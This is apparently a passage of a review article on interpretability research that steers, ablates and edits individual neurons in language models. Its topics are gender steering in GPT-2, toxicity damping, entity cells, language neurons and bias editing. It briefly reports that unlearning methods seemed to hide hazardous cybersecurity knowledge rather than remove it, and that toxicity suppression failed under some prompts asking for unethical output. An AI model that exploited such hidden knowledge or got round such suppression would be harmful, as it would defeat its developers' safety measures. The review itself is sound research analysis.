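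The samples also give some evidence that units that detect a concept better are better at inducing it. The best units for "smoke", "gold" and "retirement" had average precisions of 0.9999, 0.9996 and 0.9981, and fixing 60 units brought each topic into the unicorn story in more or less grammatical sentences. The best unit for one sense of "work" reached only 0.8508. Fixing 40 units produced no sign of work, 70 produced fragments about benches and tools, and 100 produced a page of "WORK WORK WORK". This pattern fits the hypothesis, but it comes from a few illustrative texts. The successes also continued the long unicorn prompt, while the failures continued "Once upon a time", which gives the model far less context for writing a coherent text. "Work" is also a vague concept that might be hard to write about clearly under any method.

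### Balancing "she" and "he"

The gender test is the paper's only large quantitative test of steering. Suau and colleagues combined 61 occupations with 17 sentence openings to make 1,037 contexts, such as "The nurse said that" and "The warrior slept because". They took the contexts from Vig and colleagues (2020) and left out occupations that are gendered by definition.

For each context they fixed between 0 and 300 of the top units for "woman" or for "man" in GPT-2 Medium. At each strength they generated 100 continuations, drawing every token from the model's ten likeliest candidates, and estimated

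$$\Delta p(c,k) = p(\text{she} \mid do(c,k)) - p(\text{he} \mid do(c,k))$$

where "she" also covers "her" and "he" also covers "his". The parity point is the $k$ at which this difference is zero. For "woman", the contexts of interest are those where the unmodified model favours "he", and for "man" those where it favours "she".

All contexts could reach parity. The median parity point was 15.3 units for "woman", with a 10th percentile of 1 and a 90th of 19.2. For "man" it was 3.85 units, with percentiles of 1 and 14.6. Only 16 contexts needed more than 20 units for "man", and 15 of them were about nurses. For "woman" there were 38, including contexts about warriors, priests, saints, cops and footballers. (With 100 continuations, the standard error of $\Delta p$ near parity can be as large as 0.1, so the parity point of any single context is rough. The medians should be more reliable.)

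The occupations that need more units to reach parity are the stereotyped ones, which suggests that the number of units needed, $k$, rises with the strength of the model's initial bias. Suau and colleagues averaged $k$ and the initial bias over the contexts for each occupation and found a correlation between them of −0.806 for "woman" and 0.650 for "man". The signs differ only because a bias towards "he" counts as negative. The researchers suggest that one could predict the $k$ needed for parity from the model's initial bias.

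The correlation doesn't show that fixing units acts on the model's own representation of gender, because any method that pushes gradually in one direction needs a bigger push when the model starts further away. Suppose the model chooses only between "she" and "he", and each fixed unit shifts the gap between their logits by 0.1. A context where "he" has a probability of 62% starts with a gap of 0.5, so it takes five units to make the two words equally likely. A context where "he" has 82% starts with a gap of 1.5 and takes fifteen. FUDGE acts on the output probabilities from outside the model, and its correlation for "woman" was −0.764, nearly as strong as the one for fixing units. For "man" it had almost no correlation (−0.098), which Suau and colleagues count in favour of their method. PPLM-BoW had correlations of −0.686 for "woman" and 0.502 for "man".

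### Fluency at the parity point

A method could balance the pronouns by wrecking the text, so Suau and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 65 means that the model scoring the text was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if 65 tokens were equally likely. They used the original GPT to compute it because GPT-2 had written the text.

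Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text, but repetitive text can also have low perplexity because it is easy to predict. In the conference version of the paper, Suau and colleagues therefore added Self-BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words a generated sentence shares with the other generated sentences. A lower value means more variety. The table gives the medians at the parity point, with Self-BLEU calculated on sequences of up to three words.

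| Method | Perplexity, "woman" | Perplexity, "man" | Self-BLEU, "woman" | Self-BLEU, "man" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert units | 69.5 | 64.6 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| FUDGE | 85.4 | 83.3 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| PPLM-BoW | 288.2 | 262.5 | 0.67 | 0.26 |

Expert units did better than both baselines on every measure. Their perplexity in the worst context was 80.4, which is below FUDGE's median. FUDGE's perplexity reached 150 in some contexts.

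PPLM-BoW's results show a weakness in parity as a goal. Suau and colleagues explain in the appendix that its $\Delta p$ went to zero because the probabilities of both sets of words collapsed. A model that writes neither pronoun has perfect parity by this definition. They rightly don't count this as a success, but they can rule it out only because they also looked at perplexity.

The comparison with FUDGE is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Both baselines, FUDGE and PPLM-BoW, ran with their default parameters and a one-word list, "woman" or "man", while the expert units were selected using at least 100 sentences about the concept. FUDGE was therefore used to make the word "woman" appear somewhere in the text, but the test counted "she" and "her". As a side effect, FUDGE produced the listed word with a probability above 0.5 at its parity points, and PPLM-BoW with a probability above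 0.9. Suau and colleagues expect that a richer list would help both methods, but add that it isn't obvious how to choose one.

Even at the 90th percentile of the parity points, GPT-2 Medium wrote "woman" or "man" about as often as it did without any intervention. The units for "woman" raised the probability of "she" without forcing the word "woman" into the text, so they must do more than promote the keyword that Suau and colleagues used to find them. This is better evidence that these units contain a gender concept than the advantage over FUDGE is.

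### Where the number three comes from

The paper by Suau and colleagues became known for the claim in its abstract that "as little as 3 units" can steer a model with 345 million parameters. They don't say which experiment this refers to. A model of that size has to be GPT-2 Medium, and the texts about birds, football and lead came from GPT-2 Large, so that leaves the gender test. The closest result in that test is the median of 3.85 units for "man".

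Only whole units can be fixed, so medians such as 3.85 must involve some averaging or interpolation. The plot of $\Delta p$ has marks at 0, 1, 3, 10, 30, 60, 100 and 300 units. If Suau and colleagues tested those numbers of units, then 3 was the last one before the typical context reached parity for "man". Three is not the minimum either, because one unit was enough at the 10th percentile. A more careful claim would be that fixing about four units makes "he" as likely as "she" in a typical context where GPT-2 Medium favours "she", and that the reverse takes about fifteen.

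That is still a small number, but the task is easy. After "The nurse said that", the model is already likely to write a pronoun, and "he" is probably among its top candidates, so the intervention only has to tip the choice between two likely words. In the printed samples, bringing birds into a story that had none took somewhere between 40 and 60 units, in a model with nearly twice as many units. The number of units needed to steer a model depends heavily on how far the desired text is from what the model would have written.

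The count also mixes the number of units with the strength of the intervention, because raising $k$ from 3 to 15 probably increases the total push on the residual stream. Suau and colleagues varied only the number of units and always fixed each one at its average peak. In the logit gap example, if each unit shifted the gap by 0.5 instead of 0.1, the two contexts would reach parity with one unit and three units instead of five and fifteen. So a parity point of 15 does not mean that GPT-2 Medium represents gender in 15 units. Fewer units at higher values might have had the same effect, and so might more units at lower values.

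Suau and colleagues print five continuations each for nurse and warrior, two of the most stereotyped occupations, with 30 units fixed. All five about the nurse use "he" and all five about the warrior use "she", because the researchers selected sentences that go against the model's bias. The sentences are grammatical, which is what they wanted to show. But two of the five warriors want to be with a lover or to bear children, which hints that fixing the units may change more than the pronoun.

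Both models date from 2019 and are tiny by today's standards. Expert units are specific to each model, so the count of three or four units can't be applied directly to a larger or newer one. Suau and colleagues treat gender only as man or woman, and note that the analysis could be extended to broader categories. They also leave open how the results depend on the number of example sentences, and whether the method could capture abstract qualities such as a poetic or formal style.

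### The top experts against other units

The average precision ranking is useful only if fixing the top 30 units has a different effect from fixing most other sets of 30. Suau and colleagues tested this on two contexts. For "The nurse said that", they fixed the top 30 units for "man" and measured the probability of "he". They repeated this with units 31 to 60, 61 to 90 and so on, and with ten random sets of 30. For "The doctor said that", they did the same with the units for "woman" and the probability of "she".

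In both cases the top 30 gave the highest probability, and the effect tended to shrink further down the ranking. This is the paper's most direct evidence that units which detect a concept are also good for producing it. If detection and production were unrelated, there would be no reason to expect the top group to come first both times.

The decline was uneven, however. Units 121 to 150 for "man" and units 91 to 120 for "woman" did better than neighbouring groups. Suau and colleagues offer two explanations. The ranking may miss some good units, or it may be wrong to choose units one by one, since their effects could depend on which others are fixed with them. Either would mean that the top $k$ units are not the best set of that size. GPT-2 Large has about $10^{136}$ possible sets of 30 units, which is too many to try. The parity points are therefore the number of units needed with this ranking,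 and a better choice of units might need fewer.

The control used only two of the 1,037 available contexts, and both involve occupations with a strong stereotype. Fixing the random units also probably changed the model's activations less than fixing the experts did. An expert for "man" is selected because its values differ between sentences with and without the concept, so fixing it at its "man" value in another context is likely to change it by a fair amount. A random unit has much the same value in both kinds of sentence, so fixing it may change it less on average, although this still overrides its normal variation from token to token. A fairer control would have matched the size of the change that each set made to the residual stream. Without that, the experiment can't show whether the experts' effect came from their meaning or from the size of the change.

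Even with a better control, the experiments would show only that fixing these units is enough to change the choice of a pronoun or bring in a topic, not that the units are necessary. Suau and colleagues report, without figures, that setting the units to zero did not remove a concept, which suggests that they are not necessary.

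## Switching units off: does the concept disappear?

Suau and colleagues failed to remove concepts by zeroing expert units, but this doesn't contradict their success at inducing concepts by fixing them.

### Why a few units can suffice when none is necessary

Suppose ten units each add 1 to a total when a concept is present in the text, and 0 when it is absent. The model expresses the concept whenever the total is above 5.

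| Text | Intervention | Total | Does the model express the concept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | None | 10 | Yes |
| Concept present | Zero two units | 8 | Yes |
| Concept present | Zero five units | 5 | No |
| Concept present | Halve all ten units | 5 | No |
| Concept present | Multiply two units by −3 | 2 | No |
| Concept absent | Set six units to 1 | 6 | Yes |
| Concept absent | Set two units to 3 | 6 | Yes |
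| Concept absent | Set one unit to 6 | 6 | Yes |

When all ten units start at zero, raising two of them to 3 is enough to produce the concept. But when all ten are active, zeroing those two doesn't remove it, because the other eight still add up to more than 5. Zeroing any four units doesn't remove it either, so no single unit or group of four is necessary.

An experimenter can induce the concept with fewer units by setting each one to a higher value. It takes six units at their normal value, but only one at six times that value. Zeroing can't be strengthened in this way because it only removes what a unit was adding, so the number of units that must be zeroed to remove the concept depends on how far the total was above the threshold. If the threshold were 9 instead of 5, zeroing any one unit would be enough.

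The same asymmetry probably affected the 2022 experiments. Clamping held each unit near its peak at every token, whereas zeroing removed only what the unit was contributing, which may have been very little for most tokens.

The table includes multiplication by a negative number because some researchers call it suppression or ablation. This removes a unit's contribution and also pushes the total in the opposite direction, so doing it to two units can eliminate a concept that would remain after the removal of any four.

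### Damping the units that detect toxic text

Two years after the failed zeroing, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues returned to the problem in *Whispering Experts* (2024), with toxic language as the concept. They took 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences from a collection of Wikipedia comments and again scored each unit by how well its largest value in a sentence separates the two sets. This time they used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random toxic sentence produces a higher value in the unit than a random non-toxic one. A perfect unit scores 1, and a useless one scores 0.5 whatever the sizes of the two sets.

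Their method, AurA, multiplies the value of every unit $m$ that scores above 0.5 by a factor that depends on the score:

$$z_m \leftarrow \alpha_m z_m, \qquad \alpha_m = 1 - 2(\text{AUROC}_m - 0.5)$$

A unit with an AUROC of 0.6 keeps 80% of its value, one with 0.75 keeps half, and one with 0.95 keeps a tenth. Since $z_m$ is the output of a linear layer before the nonlinear function is applied, multiplying one row of weights and one constant by $\alpha_m$ makes the change permanent. The altered model runs as fast as the original.

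Suau and colleagues compared AurA with setting the top $k$ units to zero. They measured toxicity with a classifier that scored the models' continuations of 5,000 prompts, and damage by the change in perplexity on Wikipedia text. For zeroing, they used the best $k$ they found for each model that raised perplexity by less than 2.

| Model | Original perplexity | Zeroing: toxicity divided by | Zeroing: change in perplexity | AurA: toxicity divided by | AurA: change in perplexity |
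|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 29.07 | 1.1 | −0.17 | 1.3 | −0.96 |
| Falcon-7B | 9.00 | 1.1 | −0.01 | 2.1 | +0.52 |
| Falcon-40B | 7.39 | 1.0 | −0.01 | 1.6 | +0.24 |
| MPT-7B | 5.98 | 1.1 | +0.06 | 1.8 | +0.34 |
| MPT-30B | 5.72 | 1.1 | +0.06 | 1.6 | +0.26 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.98 | 2.9 | +1.94 | 1.7 | +1.98 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.24 | 3.7 | +0.54 | 2.2 | +0.72 |

AurA's best result was on Mistral-7B, where it cut toxicity by a factor of 2.2 and raised perplexity by about 12%. But plain zeroing cut toxicity more on that model and raised perplexity less. Zeroing also removed more toxicity from Llama 2, though it lowered the model's score on a set of common-sense tests by about four points, while AurA barely lowered it. In the other five models zeroing had little effect, which fits the failure of 2022. Mistral-7B and Llama 2 both have gated neurons (SwiGLU), and Suau and colleagues leave open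 how gating interacts with the method. AurA's main advantage is that it works to some degree on all seven models without a search for the right number of units.

In MPT-7B, zeroing a few units reduced toxicity slightly, but zeroing more than 2,000 increased both toxicity and perplexity. In the toy example, zeroing more units can only lower the total. Real units also contribute to other things, and a model without thousands of them produces damaged text that the classifier may well score as toxic. Halving up to about 4,000 units instead reduced toxicity by as much as 2.3 times and raised perplexity by only 0.92. Zeroing every unit with an AUROC above 0.5, or damping them all by one fixed factor, pushed perplexity above 1,000. AurA can act on this whole group because a unit with an AUROC barely above 0.5 keeps nearly all its value.

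The control in this study is better than the one in the 2022 paper. When Suau and colleagues damped random sets of units in MPT-7B, perplexity got worse, so those units did matter to the model, but toxicity hardly changed. Disturbing the model was therefore not enough to make it less toxic. This is good evidence that units which detect toxic text also help produce it.

The concept did not disappear, however. Mistral-7B's toxicity score fell from 0.380 to 0.173 overall, but only from 0.738 to 0.486 on prompts that were themselves toxic. Human raters found text from models with AurA about half as toxic on average. In a version of Falcon-7B trained to follow instructions, AurA also halved toxicity when the prompt began with an instruction to be toxic, but it failed for some instructions that asked the model to be unethical and foolish. Suau and colleagues suggest that the Wikipedia comments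 may not cover those ideas.

They tested only toxicity. It is a fairly safe concept to suppress, because few people would want it back, whereas ablating gender neurons could also affect the meaning of words such as "mother". Still, the results are consistent with the toy example. Fixing 40 to 60 units brought birds into a GPT-2 story, while roughly halving toxicity in MPT-7B required damping thousands. The models and concepts differ, so the ratio between the two counts means little.

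### Amnesia about one person

A single person or city seems more likely to have its own unit than a broad concept like toxicity, to which many units might contribute. Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain has "grandmother cells", neurons that respond to one particular person. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for the equivalent in seven language models and called the neurons they found entity cells.

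They took 200 popular entities, mostly people, places and film titles, and put each name into phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name, they recorded the activation of every MLP neuron and standardised it, which means that they subtracted the neuron's average over 399 general prompts and divided by its standard deviation. With $z$ for the standardised activation, each neuron's score was

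$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are over the phrases about one entity. A neuron that averages 6 and varies by 1 scores 36, while one that averages 10 and varies by 10 scores only 10. The neuron with the highest score became the candidate cell for that entity.

In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these candidates were in the first six of 28 layers. Yona and colleagues point out that the architecture does not force this result. But their score may favour early layers, because it is higher when a neuron's activation at a name such as "Trump" varies little between phrases. In early layers, attention has added little information from the surrounding phrase to the name, so the activation will hardly vary. The location alone is therefore weak evidence that the model looks up an entity's identity early.

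To test whether a cell affects recall, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors from 1 down to −3 and measured how well the model still recalled facts about the entity. They scored recall relative to the unaltered model, which scores 1, and to the model's performance when an unfamiliar name replaces the entity's. When they multiplied the Obama cell's activation by −3, the score for facts about Obama fell to 0.123, while the score for facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed a set of automatic checks for this kind of selective loss.

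Yona and colleagues take this as evidence that the cells are necessary for recall, but the factor of −3 weakens the argument. If a cell has activation $a$ and write vector $w_{\text{out}}$, zeroing it changes the residual stream by $-a\,w_{\text{out}}$. Multiplying it by −3 changes the stream four times as much, by $-4a\,w_{\text{out}}$. The model might recall Obama without the cell but fail when the cell pushes strongly away from Obama. The test does show that this direction selectively influences recall.

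Their list of cells also shows some limits to the selectivity. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a cell that passed the checks for both, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan. Troy and Helen of Troy also share a cell, but it passed only for Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the activations come from the last token of the name, so some cells may respond to a word more than to an entity. Other cells must detect more than one exact string, because the search found the same Obama cell for most misspellings of his name, the same FBI cell for the acronym and the full name, and the same Paris cell in several scripts.

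To test whether a cell can also restore knowledge, Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?". At the X, they set the model's hidden vector to its average over entities and then raised one cell's activation. The model succeeded if the first token of a correct answer was among its five most likely next tokens. They used 109 questions that the model answered correctly by this standard with the name included. It succeeded on 63.3% of them when they raised the right entity's cell, compared with 1.8% with either another entity's cell or the average vector alone.

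This large difference shows that one neuron can carry enough information to select an entity, but the procedure made this easier. The average vector already gives the model the information that X is some entity, so the neuron only has to indicate which one. Yona and colleagues also chose the strength of the push separately for each entity, from values between 1 and 200 times the neuron's usual distance from its average, and they acknowledge that this choice can make the results look too good. As in the toy example, one neuron may be enough because the push is so large.

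The evidence is weaker in the other models. The table shows how many of the 200 cells passed the suppression checks and how many of the corresponding entities the model could then recall when the researchers raised up to five of its top cells.

| Model | Passed suppression checks | Recalled after raising cells |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
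| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the single top cell was enough for 74 of the 75. OLMo's suppression was also less selective, because recall of the control entity fell too. Yona and colleagues describe the causal support as weaker in all six of the other models, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the original model further trained to follow instructions, comes close. It kept the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 cells passed the checks. The newer Qwen3-8B gave more mixed results. Entity cells may therefore be much more characteristic of one model than of language models in general.

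### Facts that depend on many neurons

Shone and Dunlap (2026) reach a different conclusion about facts in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which they wrote for Anthropic's Fellows Program. They looked at what each neuron contributes to a model's output and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap argue that facts are distributed but still readable. They describe the model as recalling a fact through several interpretable paths.

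In a hypothetical example of such paths, a model completing "The spouse of Barack Obama is" might have one neuron that raises the scores of names linked to the White House, another that raises the scores of women's first names, and a third that raises the score of "Michelle" in particular. Someone could understand each neuron's role, but removing any one would leave two others that still favour the right answer.

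This result and amnesia from a single neuron could both hold, despite their apparent conflict. Yona and colleagues looked for a neuron that gives access to everything the model knows about an entity, while Shone and Dunlap looked at what it takes to break one fact. In the toy example, suppose the ten units get their input from a single earlier unit that recognises the name. Zeroing that earlier unit would silence all ten, but zeroing two of the ten would still change nothing. An entity could then depend on one early neuron even though each fact about it depends on many later ones.

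The choice of model may also explain part of the difference. Shone and Dunlap's example neuron comes from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of the models in which Yona and colleagues could restore recall for only five entities. The two studies' results for that model hardly conflict, since neither gives much evidence that single neurons control which facts it can recall.

The disagreement remains open for Qwen2.5-7B. A fair test would set each entity cell to zero, or to its average value, and count how many answers become wrong. If most answers did, the cells would be necessary in the ordinary sense. Until someone reports that result, the evidence for necessity is much weaker than the evidence that a strong push on one cell can select an entity.

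Even a wrong answer does not prove that a model has lost a fact. In their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. These methods change a model's weights, so they are not ablations, but an ablation may also block one way of reaching a fact and leave the fact available to a different prompt.

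### Switching languages off and on

The language a model writes in is a concept that researchers can both switch off and switch on through its neurons. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, did so in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo 12B and two sizes of Cohere's Aya Expanse, with 21 languages of very different types. They found the neurons with a measure called language activation probability entropy. For each neuron, one takes the share of tokens in each language on which it is active, and rescales these shares to add up to 1. With $p_j$ for the rescaled share of language $j$, the measure is

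$$H = -\sum_{j} p_j \log p_j$$

Low entropy means that a neuron is active mainly in one or a few languages. For example, a neuron that is active on 80% of French tokens and 1% of tokens in each of 20 other languages has an entropy of 1.10 (using natural logarithms), compared with 3.04 for a neuron equally active in all 21.

Gurgurov and colleagues found that the language-specific neurons cluster in the deeper layers. Related languages share some of them, and languages with non-Latin scripts have more specialised ones. They switched off unwanted languages and switched on the desired one by adding to the neurons' activations or multiplying them. This method worked across five kinds of task, including translation and question answering, and did better than established methods that replace the activations. It worked best for languages with a lot of text available for training, and similarity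 between languages also helped.

Language may be unusually easy to both promote and suppress because a model has to write in some language. Suppressing French makes every other language more likely, much as lowering "she" favours "he", whereas a topic such as birds has no such counterpart. The intervention acts on sets of neurons, so its success doesn't contradict Gurnee and colleagues' finding that zeroing one French neuron hardly affected their largest model.

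As Gurgurov and colleagues switched off more and more neurons, they also saw what they call "fallback" mechanisms for choosing a language. Switching off one language's neurons therefore affected the rest of the model.

### When later layers make up for the loss

Later layers may compensate for an ablation, meaning that units in them change their behaviour because of it and restore part of what was lost. This differs from redundancy, as in the first toy example, where the eight remaining units do exactly what they did before.

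To see how this could work, add an eleventh unit in a later layer. It can also recognise the concept in the text, but it contributes only when the total $T$ from the first ten is low. When the concept is present, it adds

$$\max(0,\; 6 - T)$$

In the intact model $T$ is 10, so the eleventh unit adds nothing. If an experimenter zeroes five units, $T$ falls to 5 and the eleventh unit adds 1, for a total of 6. If the experimenter zeroes all ten, the eleventh unit adds 6, so the total is again 6. The concept survives in both cases. Zeroing all ten units removes a contribution of 10 but lowers the total by only 4, so this ablation makes them look much less important than they are in normal use.

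A backup unit like this is useful even though training does not normally involve deleting chosen units, because the signs of a concept vary in strength in ordinary text. The unit adds support when the first ten units respond weakly and stays inactive when they respond strongly. Ablating those ten can affect the later layers in much the same way as a text with faint signs.

Normalisation can have a similar effect without any backup unit. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), with one neuron supplying the whole first coordinate and other neurons supplying the second. Dividing by the vector's length, which is 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). If the neuron goes to zero, the stream becomes (0, 4) and the next block receives (0, 1). The second coordinate has grown by a quarter although nothing was added to it. If that coordinate also promotes the concept, normalisation makes up part of the loss.

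An experimenter can measure compensation by running the ablation twice. In the first run, the later layers can respond to the ablation, which gives the total effect. In the second, the experimenter holds the later layers' outputs at the values they had in the intact model, which leaves only the direct effect. For the ten toy units, the total effect is a drop of 4 and the direct effect a drop of 10. When the direct effect is much larger than the total effect, a small total effect is poor evidence that the units did nothing.

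Compensation also makes it harder to find all the units that matter. The eleventh unit does not activate on any text in the intact model, so its average precision would be no better than chance, and gradient attribution would give it a score of zero. Ablating it alone would change nothing. It can be detected only after the first ten are ablated, so a search that scores every unit once, in the intact model, would miss it.

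## Gender: stereotype and word meaning in the same units

Gender is the concept that researchers have traced most often through the units of language models, partly because a single word, "she" or "he", shows which gender a model has associated with a person. Unlike birds and toxicity, gender involves both word meaning and stereotype. "Woman" is linked to "she" by its meaning, while "nurse" is linked to "she" by a stereotype. Someone who ablates gender neurons to reduce bias wants to remove the stereotype and keep the meaning, which is possible only if the two depend on different units.

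### One sentence about a nurse

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) borrowed a method from the statistics of cause and effect. In the method's standard example, a drug for a disease gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. In a language model, a change to the text corresponds to the drug, and a hidden unit corresponds to the aspirin.

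Their measure of bias, $y$, is the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so $y$ was 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", "he" got 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, so $y$ rose to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or about 93. To find the part of a unit $z$ in this, they ran the model twice more:

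$$\text{direct} = \frac{y(\text{man},\, z_{\text{nurse}})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1, \qquad \text{indirect} = \frac{y(\text{nurse},\, z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1$$

The direct effect is the relative change in $y$ when the text contains "man" but the unit keeps the value it had with "nurse". The indirect effect is the relative change when the text still contains "nurse" and only the unit takes its "man" value. If this raised $y$ from 0.14 to 0.21, the indirect effect would be 0.5.

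They did this for 2,873 sentences, built from 17 openings and 169 occupations. Their "neurons" were coordinates of the residual stream at the occupation word, from the embedding (the vector looked up for the word) to the last layer. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues report in the shorter conference version, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, that changing 4% of these coordinates in GPT-2 Small had as much effect as changing all of them. GPT-2 Small has 768 coordinates in the embedding and in each of its 12 layers, so 4% is about 400.

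That is a small fraction of the whole model, but far more than three or four units. The measure is a ratio, so small effects can compound. A coordinate that raises $y$ by 1.2% does almost nothing alone, but if the effects multiplied, 400 of them would raise it more than a hundredfold. The average total effect in GPT-2 Small was 112.

Most of the top coordinates were in the embedding and the first layer. The design favours this result because giving every embedding coordinate its "man" value is the same as replacing the word, so it must produce the full effect. By the later layers, attention has already copied information about "nurse" to the words after it, where this intervention can't change it. But the design doesn't fully determine the location. When Vig and colleagues replaced the occupation with "person" and measured the probability of "they", only about 30 of the top 100 coordinates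 were in the embedding and the first layer. They take this as a sign that embeddings lack a clear representation of neutral gender, though "they" may also have referred to several people.

To study attention, Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where "was caring" fits the nurse and "was screaming" fits the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and measured how much of the effect went through each attention head. In GPT-2 Small, 10 of the 144 heads together matched the effect of all 144, and the first six they selected were in layers 4 and 5. They note that many of the other heads reduced the effect. Earlier work had already found that one of the strongest heads links pronouns to the nouns they refer to, which a model has to do whether or not it is biased.

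"Man" is male by definition, so giving a unit the value it has for "man" brings that meaning into a sentence about a nurse. The test shows that the highest-ranked units carry gender from the noun to the pronoun, but it can't show whether they carry stereotypes in particular.

### Gender neurons and general neurons

Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, looked for neurons related to gender in Llama-7B, Meta's first model of that size. They counted 483,328 neurons, of which 352,256 are MLP neurons and the rest are coordinates inside the attention heads. They started with two prompts. The model ranked "woman" above "man" as the next word after "The nurse is a", and "man" above "woman" after "The guard is a".

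They scored late neurons by how much each one raised the log probability of the gendered word, and early neurons by how strongly their write vectors activate the important attention neurons. They interpreted each neuron with the logit lens, which multiplies its write vector by the matrix that produces the logits to show which words it promotes and suppresses. One neuron in layer 20 promotes "herself", "mother" and "woman" and suppresses "himself", "son" and "male". Its activation was 1.09 for the nurse and −0.03 for the guard. A neuron in layer 14 promotes the masculine words, and its activation was −0.06 for the nurse and 0.18 for the guard. The same neuron can push towards either gender, depending on the sign of its activation.

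Other neurons scored just as highly but had nothing to do with gender. They sit in the first layers and respond to the special token that marks the start of a text. The model processes text from left to right, so a later word such as "nurse" or "guard" can't affect the activation at that token, and these neurons have the same activation for both sentences. Yu and Ananiadou call them general neurons. When they set two of them to zero, accuracy fell from 63.5% to 31.5% on reading comprehension and from 51.9% to 7.5% on arithmetic, and the model answered "3+5=" with 1. Both neurons stayed in the top ten even after averaging over 1,000 sentences about gender.

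Their editing method is designed to avoid changing such neurons. They started with the top 50 late MLP, top 50 attention and top 50 early MLP neurons, and excluded any that mattered mainly at the start token. They then ablated the remaining candidates one at a time, measured the effect on bias and on arithmetic, and chose 50 to set to zero, about 0.01% of the neurons they counted.

| Llama-7B | Original | 50 filtered neurons | 50 unfiltered neurons | Fine-tuning |
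|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet score (higher is better) | 58.5 | 61.6 | 70.4 | 65.3 |
| WinoGender gap (lower is better) | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Physical common sense, % | 78.8 | 78.8 | 53.2 | 76.6 |
| Science questions, % | 70.7 | 70.5 | 25.4 | 62.6 |
| Reading comprehension, % | 63.5 | 63.5 | 28.5 | 55.5 |
| Arithmetic, % | 51.9 | 52.0 | 2.0 | 54.2 |

The unfiltered neurons come from an earlier method of theirs that uses the same kinds of score. Fine-tuning means further training, here on 1,000 sentences with the stereotype reversed. It reduced bias more than the filtered edit did, but made the model worse at science questions and reading. The filtered edit did almost no harm to the four ordinary tasks. (Arithmetic is the weakest evidence for this, because it was also one of the criteria for choosing the neurons.)

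The benefit was also small. In Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on Llama, the same method raised the StereoSet score from 60.1 to 61.0. None of the four ordinary tasks tests whether the model still refers to a woman as "she". This is the ability most at risk, because the neurons in question promote words like "mother" and "woman".

### Testing facts and stereotypes side by side

Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, built a set of prompts to test for this damage. They use "factual gender" for a word whose meaning includes gender, such as "sister", and "stereotypical gender" for a word that is only associated with a gender, such as "nurse". Each prompt contains one kind of gender cue, and the model has to supply another. "The sister is nice, isn't" should continue with "she" because of what "sister" means, but only a stereotype leads to "she" after "The nurse is nice, isn't". The cues include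 pronouns, names, nouns, occupations and adjectives such as "nurturing". The full set has 91,490 prompts, of which they used 6,992.

They first looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-7B. The method, EAP-IG, gives every connection from a component $u$ to a later component $v$ a score:

$$(z'_u - z_u)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\!\left(z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)}{\partial z_v}$$

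Here $L$ is the loss, and $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the original prompt and of a prompt with the opposite gender. The first factor is how much $u$'s output changes between the two prompts. The rest is how sensitive the loss is to what $v$ receives, averaged over $m = 5$ steps from the altered prompt to the original. The circuit consists of the highest-scoring connections, added until it recovers at least 80% of the model's performance. Even a circuit of 10,000 connections has less than 1% of the total.

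To measure how far two tasks share a mechanism, they used the circuit from one task to perform the other. In Llama, the circuit for stereotypes in prompts like "The nurse identifies as" was completely faithful on factual prompts like "She identifies as", with a score of 1.0. It did better on the factual prompts than the circuit they had found for those prompts. Circuits for nouns such as "sister" also did well on the stereotypical prompts.

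A perfect score does not prove that one mechanism does both jobs, because three features of the test make sharing likely from the outset. First, the components are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so two tasks can share a connection and still use different neurons within a block. Second, both tasks end in the same answer, "female", so they probably share the last steps. Third, the altered version of a stereotypical prompt replaces the nurse with a man, as in the nurse experiment of 2020. The difference between the two prompts then includes factual gender, so a circuit for the stereotype will include connections that carry factual gender.

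### Ablating the stereotype neurons

The neuron experiment avoids these problems, because it ranks individual MLP neurons and doesn't use an altered prompt. Veloso and Schütze used integrated gradients, a more careful form of activation times gradient. For a neuron with activation $a$, it takes the gradient at 20 evenly spaced values up to $a$:

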